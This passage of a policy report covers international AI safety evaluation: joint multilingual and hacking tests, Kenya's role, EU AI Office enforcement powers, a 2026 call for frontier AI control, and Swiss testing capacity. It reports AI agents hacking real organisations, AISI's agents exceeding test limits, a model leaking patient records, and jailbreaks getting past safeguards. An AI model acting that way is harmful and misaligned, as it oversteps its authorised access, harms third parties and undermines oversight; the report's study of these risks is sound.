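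Most settings made little difference to the score, which depended mainly on which collection of challenges the institutes used. Cybench was much harder than Intercode. Model E did worse at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The report, which nine teams wrote together, attributes Model E's drop to the wrong model in its closing list of key findings.

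Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million gave almost no extra successes, because the models had stopped making progress before 1 million. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently, and AISI's tests in 2026 showed that they do.

Faults in the test environment probably lowered the scores too. Evaluators searched the records of failed Intercode attempts for signs of such faults and found them in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In one challenge, the agent was told to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone ruined 4 of 10 attempts. In another, the agent could not download a file it needed. A careful reader could find both faults in the transcripts without running a model.

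The Network does not seem to have held a fourth exercise. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) describes the Network's new guidance and its members' papers but no new joint test. Other evaluators use the earlier results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the Singapore-led testing in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how protections weaken outside English.

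The table compares the three exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Languages and tasks | Who did what | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | Mathematics, reading and exam questions | US, UK and Singapore led | Methods differed between institutes |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (open) | Ten languages, 699 English prompts plus translations | Singapore ran all the tests; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | One run per language |
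| Agents (fraud and leaks), July 2025 | Two agents, one open and one closed, not named | Nine languages, 156 tasks in each | Singapore ran the main tests; national teams judged them | Safety and competence mixed in one score |
| Agents (hacking), July 2025 | Two open models, not named | 119 hacking challenges | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Kenya, Canada and South Korea analysed them | Faulty test environments |

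### What Kenya contributed

Kenya is the best test of what a country can do in the Network without a large institute. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya at the San Francisco launch, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* says President William Ruto created the post in March 2024. The reports on the joint tests credit a "Kenya AISI", but there is little public sign that this is a permanent institute. When a university near Nairobi hosted a discussion of AI risks in September 2026, an official from the ICT Security Directorate spoke for the government, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

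A very small group seems to do Kenya's technical work. The same four Kenyans appear to be listed as contributors to both the multilingual and the agent report, though the lists do not give people's countries. In the agent exercise, the Kenyan team analysed Kiswahili, wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them, and helped analyse the hacking results. The other fraud and leak tasks came from existing public collections, so Kenya was the only country to write new ones.

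The Kiswahili results are useful to a Kenyan ministry. In one case the stronger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. The weaker model often switched to English halfway through an answer, and it failed all 29 malicious tasks about sensitive information. Judging by the Japanese team's figures, it passed only about three of the same tasks in English. The model was unsafe in both languages, and chance could easily explain a gap of three, so the exercise was too small to show that it was worse in Kiswahili.

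Singapore ran the Kiswahili tests, so they do not show whether Kenya could run its own. Australia's Department of Industry (2025) does not list Kenya among the governments at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, where the directors discussed the results Kenya had helped to produce. A small team can evidently supply language skills and new tasks, but it may have less say in what the Network does next.

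### What pooling results can fix

Joint tests can reduce *sampling error*, the part of a result that comes from chance. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 50% and one institute tests it on 156 tasks. The standard error, a measure of how far the result typically falls from the true rate by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 156) = 0.040, or 4 percentage points

With 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is ±7.8 points, about twice the standard error. If three institutes each use a different set of 156 tasks and average their results, the margin falls to ±4.5 points, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of tasks.

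But institutes also get different results for reasons other than chance. One may translate more literally, have stricter reviewers or run the model on different software. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, *k* the number of institutes and *n* the number of tasks at each, the standard error of the average is

√(*s*²/*k* + 0.25/*kn*)

Adding tasks at each institute shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect, assuming for illustration that *s* is 5 percentage points.

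| Institutes | Tasks at each | Total tasks | 95% margin from chance alone | 95% margin with differences between institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 156 | ±7.8 points | ±12.6 points |
| 3 | 156 | 468 | ±4.5 points | ±7.2 points |
| 3 | 1,560 | 4,680 | ±1.4 points | ±5.8 points |
| 9 | 520 | 4,680 | ±1.4 points | ±3.6 points |

If three institutes do ten times as much testing, they reduce the full margin only from 7.2 to 5.8 points. Spreading the same 4,680 tasks over nine institutes lowers it to 3.6, so adding an institute can reduce the margin more than adding runs at an existing one. This holds only if the institutes' quirks are independent and tend to cancel out. If all nine use the challenge with the wrong file name, averaging their results does not reduce the error.

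For the agent exercise, the Canadian section gives the stronger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, the Korean section as 59.5% and the French section as 60%. Chance did not cause this small difference, because the main test had only one run per language, and more runs would not have removed it. The teams may have differed in how they treated runs that nobody could assess.

More attempts at the same tasks also have limited value. In the hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. If uncertainty had come only from chance variation between attempts, going from five attempts to ten would have reduced it by another 29%. Most of the remaining uncertainty probably came from differences between tasks, which only new tasks could reduce. A country that can write ten good tasks may therefore help more than a country that reruns other countries' tasks.

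### What the 2026 guidance settles

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points its members agreed on, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should look for faults in the transcripts, state how uncertain the results are, describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and consider how it behaves in other languages and cultures.

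The Network did not always follow this sensible advice in its own tests. Outsiders cannot exactly repeat the agent exercise because the report withholds the names of the models. The fraud and leak results also came from single runs, as did the multilingual results.

The February list left five questions open:

- whether evaluators should always start from a theory of how a model could cause harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
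- what information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone

In July the Network finished its first guidance document, written for third-party evaluators. It explains how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and find errors in the records. Non-member countries can also use it. Individual members also published essays on three of the February questions. The most useful for a small country is from France's institute. It advises evaluators to ask first whose decision the test will inform and which result would change it, then start with a test that needs few resources and go further only if it finds something. Canada's institute argued for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous biological or hacking material and details of jailbreaks.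 Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems.

Each essay gives one institute's view, so the Network has not yet settled those questions. In its July account, AISI mentions no essay on theories of harm or report templates. The members plan to work next on more shared practices, particularly for agents.

### What the UK and US should share

What to share matters most for the two members with the closest ties to frontier companies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes checking whether information useful to other institutes might include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If neither applies, the institutes should share the information with the whole Network. If either does, they should withhold it for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear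 cases should be decided individually.

| Thurnherr's advice | Examples | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on setting up an institute, testing standards, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident | AISI's Inspect is free; the hacking exercise used an American version of Cybench |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, results after a model's release | AISI publishes some hacking results but says little about individual models' biological abilities |
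| Withhold by default | Results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | No joint test is known to have used an unreleased model |

Thurnherr's main argument for caution is that companies would stop cooperating if institutes passed on the companies' secrets. This is a serious risk for AISI, which depends on the companies' consent. Sharing too much harmless material also has drawbacks. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same mistakes, and an institute that has publicised a strategy may find it harder to change it.

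The proposal assumes that the UK and the US are in a similar position, but the American restrictions on AISI's access in 2026 weakened that assumption. Thurnherr did foresee that the two institutes might lose their information advantage and said the framework would need frequent revision.

A detailed report on a break-in at an AI company could help a thief steal its models, but Thurnherr allows for sharing less detailed reports. That exception could also cover a short warning to a government whose systems an AI company's agent has entered.

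### Associate and observer members

Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes and access to everything the Network shares. Countries just starting work on AI safety would be associate members, able to join working groups and use some of the shared resources. Observers would contribute expertise to particular projects but have no role in decisions. They could include universities, companies, international organisations and governments with no AI safety programme.

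This would be a clear improvement for a country with no institute. It could join a project on, say, fraud in its own language without first setting up a laboratory, and the Network would not have to trust it with sensitive methods. Adan and colleagues also suggested a joint fund for members who could not pay for their own part in a working group. Without such a fund, a ministry with no staff to spare might gain little from free membership in a group.

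Kenya is formally one of ten members, but under these criteria it would probably have been an associate and lost any vote. Core members would also need strong computer security, which a small ministry might struggle to provide. The Network could avoid demoting Kenya by keeping the ten members' current status and adding observers for individual projects. It would still have to decide how to choose among many applicants, and Adan and colleagues warned that too many observers could make the Network unwieldy.

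*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests two other ways to include more countries. Neighbours could share a regional institute and send one representative, as the EU does. Members could also recognise each other's evaluations, so that a model tested by one institute would not need a full test by every other. Recognition would save money, but it would also spread mistakes. If other governments had accepted the 2025 hacking scores without reading the transcripts, they would also have accepted scores from broken challenges.

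### Methods without access

A sceptic could object that the Network shares methods but not access to models, and that access is what countries without an institute lack. The record supports the first claim. The founding statement promises joint exercises and the sharing of results "as appropriate", but not access to unreleased models. Membership would not have got Kenya an early test of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, when even the Network's coordinator could not get one.

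A country needs early access to a model if it wants to warn people before release, but not to find out whether a model already in use leaks patient records in Kiswahili or helps with fraud in Telugu. Developers may not have tested for these problems, and foreign institutes often lack speakers of these languages. For such work, shared methods and a partner who can run the models are much more useful than a few days with an unreleased version.

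A better criticism is that the joint tests have been too few and too mild. The Network published three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and apparently none in the following year, while models' hacking abilities grew rapidly. None tested whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Model F often gave up on hacking challenges in 2025, and by the end of 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a simulated attack on a hardened network. Governments can still learn from the Network how to design a multilingual test or check a transcript, but they can learn very little from its published scores about the models their citizens now use.

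## Shared evaluators in the European Union and proposals for a global one

The Network's members share methods, but the Network cannot make a company give access to a model. The European Union can do this for its 27 member states, most of which have no institute. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and test them, and the Commission can fine developers that refuse. By mid-October the office had sent out many questions but had announced no test. In September, leaders from 20 countries, not including the United States, proposed exploring a global institution with some similar functions.

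### What the AI Office may demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm, its developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The Act as adopted presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models are not automatically exempt, and that models on sale before August 2025 have a transition period.

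National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can start by requiring developers to provide the documents they must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. A developer that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine.

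If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer has answered every question. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, where each member state has a representative.

The EU's rules provide for more access than AISI's voluntary agreements are known to guarantee. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access as the developer's employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for a company to learn the test questions and train a later model on them.

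The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, choosing them from the scientific panel described below, through an open call, or by an ordinary tender. Among other factors, it has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but because private evaluators often work for developers, the rule could exclude some of the most experienced ones.

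If an evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market, but only if the developer appears to have broken the Act. It might therefore be unable to impose an emergency ban on a model that proved dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule.

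The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### The scientific panel

The Commission selects the members of the scientific panel, which now has 60 experts. *Article 68* of the Act requires them to have expertise in AI and be independent of every AI developer. One member is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. The panel first met in the summer of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

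The panel's strongest tool is a *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office. Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets the panel issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers, but the Act does not oblige it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

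An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, under the rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes. The rule counts all members, so absences make an urgent alert harder to issue. If 20 experts were unavailable in August, 31 of the other 40 (78%) would have to agree.

National authorities can also use the panel. The European Commission's (2025) call for experts described the job as advising both the AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 69 of the Act, a member state can call on the panel's experts to help it enforce the law, though it may have to pay them. This lets a small country consult specialists it could not hire full-time. But Article 90 gives national authorities no right to trigger an alert.

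### How a small member state could raise a concern

Suppose hospitals in a small member state use an appointment assistant that a local company built on an American frontier model. The country's cyber agency finds that the assistant sometimes breaks into other hospitals' systems when it cannot complete a task. The *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the AI Act, suspects that the model is at fault and that hospitals elsewhere in the EU are in danger.

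The authority can start with the assistant. It can get the local company's documents, data and source code, and intervene if the product is dangerous, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. It cannot do the same to the American developer. The rule reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. A national authority can ask the Commission to use that power if the authority's own work requires it, but the rule sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the Commission to agree.

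The local company builds on the developer's model, so it can itself complain about the developer through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint from the company and a request from the authority, both with the same server logs attached, would be harder to ignore than either alone.

| Step | Who decides | What the small state can do |
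|---|---|---|
| Investigate the hospital assistant | National authority | Demand documents and code, and act against the product |
| Ask for action on the model | Commission | Send evidence and propose a joint investigation |
| Issue a qualified alert | Scientific panel | Consult its experts, but not vote |
| Begin an evaluation | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Argue its case as one of 27 Board members |
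| Test the model | AI Office or the experts it appoints | Encourage its own researchers to apply |
| Restrict or recall the model | Commission | Hear of the decision through the Board, but not veto it |

The state has the most influence at the start, when it holds the evidence and can act alone. It would have less if the hospitals had bought the assistant directly from the model's developer, because the AI Office supervises products that a developer builds on its own model. The authority also has fewer rules to enforce because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until at least 2 December 2027.

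The state might still not learn exactly what the AI Office found. The office must inform the Board of the measures it takes, but these articles do not require it to give each country a full test report. An authority that asks for an investigation would be wise to ask in the same letter for any results that affect its hospitals.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office started slowly, but according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it now employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If 20 of them only tested models, they could cover four risks and about 16 models a year, by the rough formula used earlier for a team of seven. But many of them presumably spend their time on compliance work, and AISI's technical staff is more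 than twice the size of the whole unit.

In its published answers on enforcement, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The dialogues have had some value. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that in July 2026 the two companies told the Commission, before they told the public, that their agents had hacked other organisations. The companies evidently saw some reason to keep the Commission informed even though it could not yet fine anyone.

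The Commission took the first formal step in August, when it wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes the requests in more detail, though it dates them to 29 August, which must be too late because Borak had already reported them. One set asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

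According to Mondaq, it was this second set that went to more than 30 companies. If so, the number that had to answer questions about safety is unknown and could be much smaller. The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). So a company's absence from the list would not mean that the Commission was unconcerned about it.

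In October Virkkunen confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents their agents had caused. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office had sent both companies questions on the advice of the scientific panel, which met on 9 October. The questions covered the same subjects as the safety requests in August, so they may not have been new. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. Arab 48 notes that a request for information does not establish that a company broke the law.

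There is no public sign that the office has used Article 92 to evaluate a model or appointed an outside expert to do so. Ten weeks is a short time to send questions, read the answers and prepare a test, so it is too early to tell whether the office will use the power. For now, a member state that wants to know how well a frontier model can hack has to rely on AISI's results or the developer's own.

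### Legal power and testing experience

The AI Office can demand models for testing, whereas AISI can only ask for them. However, the AI Office has no public record of tests comparable to those AISI has run over the past three years.

In the spring of 2026, experience mattered more than legal powers in getting access to models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, AISI was already testing Anthropic's Mythos model while the Commission still had no access after "four to five meetings" with the company. OpenAI had offered the Commission a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity. The Decoder concluded that European regulators depended on companies' goodwill. That was fair in May, but the Commission's powers did not begin until August, so the episode shows only what happens without them. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency,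 Pisonero Hernández reports.

Legal power would be especially useful for checking how a developer trained a model, since the AI Office could demand the training records that AISI normally works without. The office could also test for as long as it needed, whereas AISI had to fit its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra into the last few days before release.

These powers are weakest before release, when testing does the most good. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that testing models before release was "key to reducing risk". The Act requires an evaluation before an advanced model goes on sale, but the developer carries it out. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase unless the model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some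 lawyers dispute even that exception, arguing that the Act covers only models already on the market.

Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could argue that it had never put the model on the European market and had no obligations to the AI Office. The US restrictions would then have shut out the AI Office as completely as they did AISI. The Commission could challenge the argument in court, but a ruling would probably come long after newer models had replaced Mythos 5.1.

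For a member state worried about a model its hospitals already use, the AI Office is still the better partner because, unlike AISI, it can force the developer to answer its questions. AISI is more useful for early warning, as long as it has access to the models. The AI Office could also gain experience faster than AISI could gain legal power, because it can recruit, hire outside experts and use AISI's free software, whereas AISI would need an act of Parliament.

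Few other countries could copy the EU's approach, because developers follow its rules to keep selling to about 450 million people. Neighbouring countries could pool their markets as the EU does, but they would first need a common authority that they all trusted with similar powers over developers.

### The joint statement of 21 September 2026

At the United Nations in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed wider cooperation. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), followed the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems.

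Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish text has 22 names, but two are Finnish (the president and the prime minister) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- **EU members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Others:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

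The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission, possibly by counting Finland twice. The statement remained open to new signatories, so later lists may be longer.

Only half of the Network's ten members were represented among the signatories: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign, and neither did China, India or New Zealand. Most of the signatories have no working institute, so the group included many of the governments that most need somebody else's evaluations, but not those of the countries where most frontier developers are based.

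The statement asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

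The first demand is less strict than it sounds, because the signatories address it to companies and do not say who would make the testing mandatory. This makes little difference for the eight EU members, since the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The other twelve would have to pass their own laws or rely on the companies' promises.

The second demand matters most to a country with no institute, but it could mean several things. A government might meet it by sending another country a test report, training that country's researchers or testing a model at that country's request. These options differ greatly in cost and usefulness, and the statement includes no funding for any of them. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that practical work had to back up international cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international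 call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Singapore's institute already does such work in the Network's joint tests.

### What an international institution would do

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the countries concerned, to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. A similar body for AI could send trusted evaluators into companies and report to every member, including those that have no evaluators of their own.

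The comparison is limited because an inspector can weigh uranium, but a model's measured ability depends heavily on how the evaluator tests it. AISI's results on hacking tasks varied greatly with the token budget. If states had agreed to meet once a model could complete 10-hour tasks, the choice of budget would have decided whether they met. The institution would therefore have to standardize its test methods before its thresholds could be meaningful. The Network's guidance would be a good starting point.

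The founders would also have to decide whether the institution should test models itself. "Enable verification" could mean running a laboratory, approving other evaluators or checking their reports. Approving evaluators would be cheaper and would avoid creating another place from which thieves could steal a model, but a laboratory would do more for countries that cannot judge a foreign evaluator's work.

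None of this exists yet. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the statement and encouraged safety institutes to work with the UN's own scientific panel on AI. That panel, which is separate from the EU's, published a brief on the loss of human control the same day. The panel could help governments agree on the evidence, but it has no power to demand access to a model.

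### The American position

Well before the statement, in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The instruction to CAISI to guard against foreign regulation of American technology follows the same policy. An institution without American support could not count on seeing the leading American models before release, since the US government showed in June that it could cut off foreign access within hours.

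The Trump administration has been more willing to deal directly with China, which did not sign either. The Straits Times reported that senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. These could reduce the danger of a misunderstanding between the two powers, but they would help a third country whose health portal an American AI agent has entered only if the US or China passed on the warning.

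The signatories could still start without either power. A small international team could test open-weight models, including the Chinese ones, and publish the results for every government. It could also collect incident reports from countries that agree to share them. This would fall well short of an IAEA for AI, but it would meet part of the statement's second demand and give the institution some experience before it asked for access to closed models.

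Stanciuc reports that Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. This plan has an advantage over the September statement because the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so the US government could block any agreement that gave foreign evaluators a right of access to American models. Small signatories of the statement, such as Iceland and Moldova, also do not belong to the group.

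## What a country can contribute without an institute

A country can contribute without waiting for an international agreement. Its universities can test publicly available models, and its agencies can lend specialists. Its government can fund research, sign an agreement with an existing institute or hire private evaluators. Switzerland already has most of what this takes, including two leading technical universities, a large public supercomputer and an openly published language model. But it has no government body that tests frontier models, and it does not belong to the Network.

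### What Switzerland already has

The Swiss National AI Institute is a research partnership between two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and does not test other developers' models for the government. It can draw on more than 70 professors and on Alps, a public supercomputer with over 10,000 AI chips, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The board allocated CHF 20 million to the research programme for 2025 to 2028, and the programme started with 10 million hours of chip time. Training a national language model was expected to take about 3 million chip hours, according to EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* (2025).

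That model, Apertus, came out in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team published the weights, the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model from each stage of training.

The developers also ran standard safety tests and, before release, checked the model by hand in nine areas, including weapons, hacking, harmful health advice and defamation of private people. Like AI companies, they were testing their own product. Swiss researchers have also tested foreign models. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion of EPFL showed that fairly simple attacks could get past the safeguards of leading American models. But there is little public sign that any Swiss body does such work regularly for the government.

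Apertus is not a frontier model, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones, so testing it reveals little about what Mythos can do. Its training record is more useful to evaluators. AISI often cannot tell whether a closed model has learned a general rule or was only trained on a scenario like the test. With Apertus, a researcher can search the training data for such a scenario and run the test on successive versions of the model to see when the behaviour changed. If this produced a reliable way to distinguish the two explanations, the EU's AI Office could apply it to the training records it has the power to demand.

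### Testing models that are already public

A university or company can test a public model with a few engineers, some computing power and free software. AISI's Inspect is the obvious choice. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The *dataset* holds the tasks and, where there is one, the correct answer. The *solver* controls how the model works on each task, for instance by giving it a single prompt or letting it use tools over many steps. The *scorer* marks the result by comparing it with the correct answer, running a program or having another model judge it. Because these parts are separate, a team can swap models without changing the rest of the test. Inspect also logs each run, so others can check how the model got its score.

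A new team can start with the more than 200 ready-made tests in Inspect Evals, a companion collection, instead of writing its own. AISI reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and that METR built its testing platform on Inspect.

Inspect does not provide computers, contain dangerous agents or cover costs. AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, explains how to build the rest in five layers, each of which a team can adopt separately.

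| Layer | What it covers | What a Swiss university would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect, and ways to make tests repeatable | Good tasks, and people who can judge the answers |
| Isolate | Containing agents according to how risky the test is | Staff who watch the runs |
| Connect | Access to model providers, with records of use and spending | Accounts and a budget |
| Run | Researchers' machines, data and computing | Engineers to maintain them |
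| Scale | Running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer | Time on Alps |

The last layer matters because large models don't fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, the bigger version of Apertus takes up 140 gigabytes, more than many AI chips can hold, and the leading open-weight models are much larger.

Following the Playbook does not guarantee safety. AISI's own agents went beyond the limits of a test only five weeks after it published the Playbook. A university that is new to this work should therefore start with question-and-answer tests, which need no internet access, and postpone tests of hacking agents until it has people to watch them.

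Evaluators can test a public model quickly and without the developer's permission. Within nine days of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They found it about as good as leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. AISI put it months behind at carrying out attacks, which is a different skill, so the results do not necessarily conflict. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes another evaluation, which found GLM-5.2 far behind on safety.

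The computing can also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the approximate cost of one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range such as "The Last Ones".

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $850 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $460 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $12 |

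These estimates use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed. Even the highest price is 85 cents per million tokens, compared with the $10 assumed earlier for a team of seven. At GLM-5.2's price, the maximum cost of the 780 hacking attempts falls from $390,000 to about $18,000. Computing is therefore a smaller obstacle for a poor country than the earlier estimate suggests, at least with these models.

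Closed models are harder to test after release because the developer's filters stay on. In July, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to understand the attack on its own systems. Its engineer Lewis Tunstall said the models blocked all of the company's requests and it had to use open ones instead, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*. A university with an ordinary account would therefore do better to test how closed models perform in everyday use, such as whether they give good medical advice in Italian.

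### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months combines two results. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. CAISI, the American institute, found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That lag of about six months roughly agrees with AISI's estimate.

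Six months is a long time when abilities grow this fast. If the length of hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best closed model can complete tasks longer than an open-weight model's by a factor of

2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 with a four-month lag

2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8 with a seven-month lag

If the best closed model could complete 14-hour tasks, the best open-weight model would manage tasks of about 5 to 8 hours. A team that tested only open-weight models would then underestimate the frontier by about 6 to 9 hours.

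The true gap may be larger. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. In July, its joint test with CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, still trailed the leading American models. But AISI did not try especially hard to get the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its figures also cover only hacking, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

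Developers can also delay publishing weights or stop publishing them. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because people might use them for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was responsible, but it left outside testers waiting. Graphistry has suggested that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly by copying the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If it is true, the lag could grow when American companies restrict access to their best models.

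The lag matters most for early warning. A Swiss team with access only to open-weight models could not have told its government in April what Mythos Preview could do. In June, it could have tested GLM-5.2 to find out what a criminal could do with it.

### Tests in local languages and under local law

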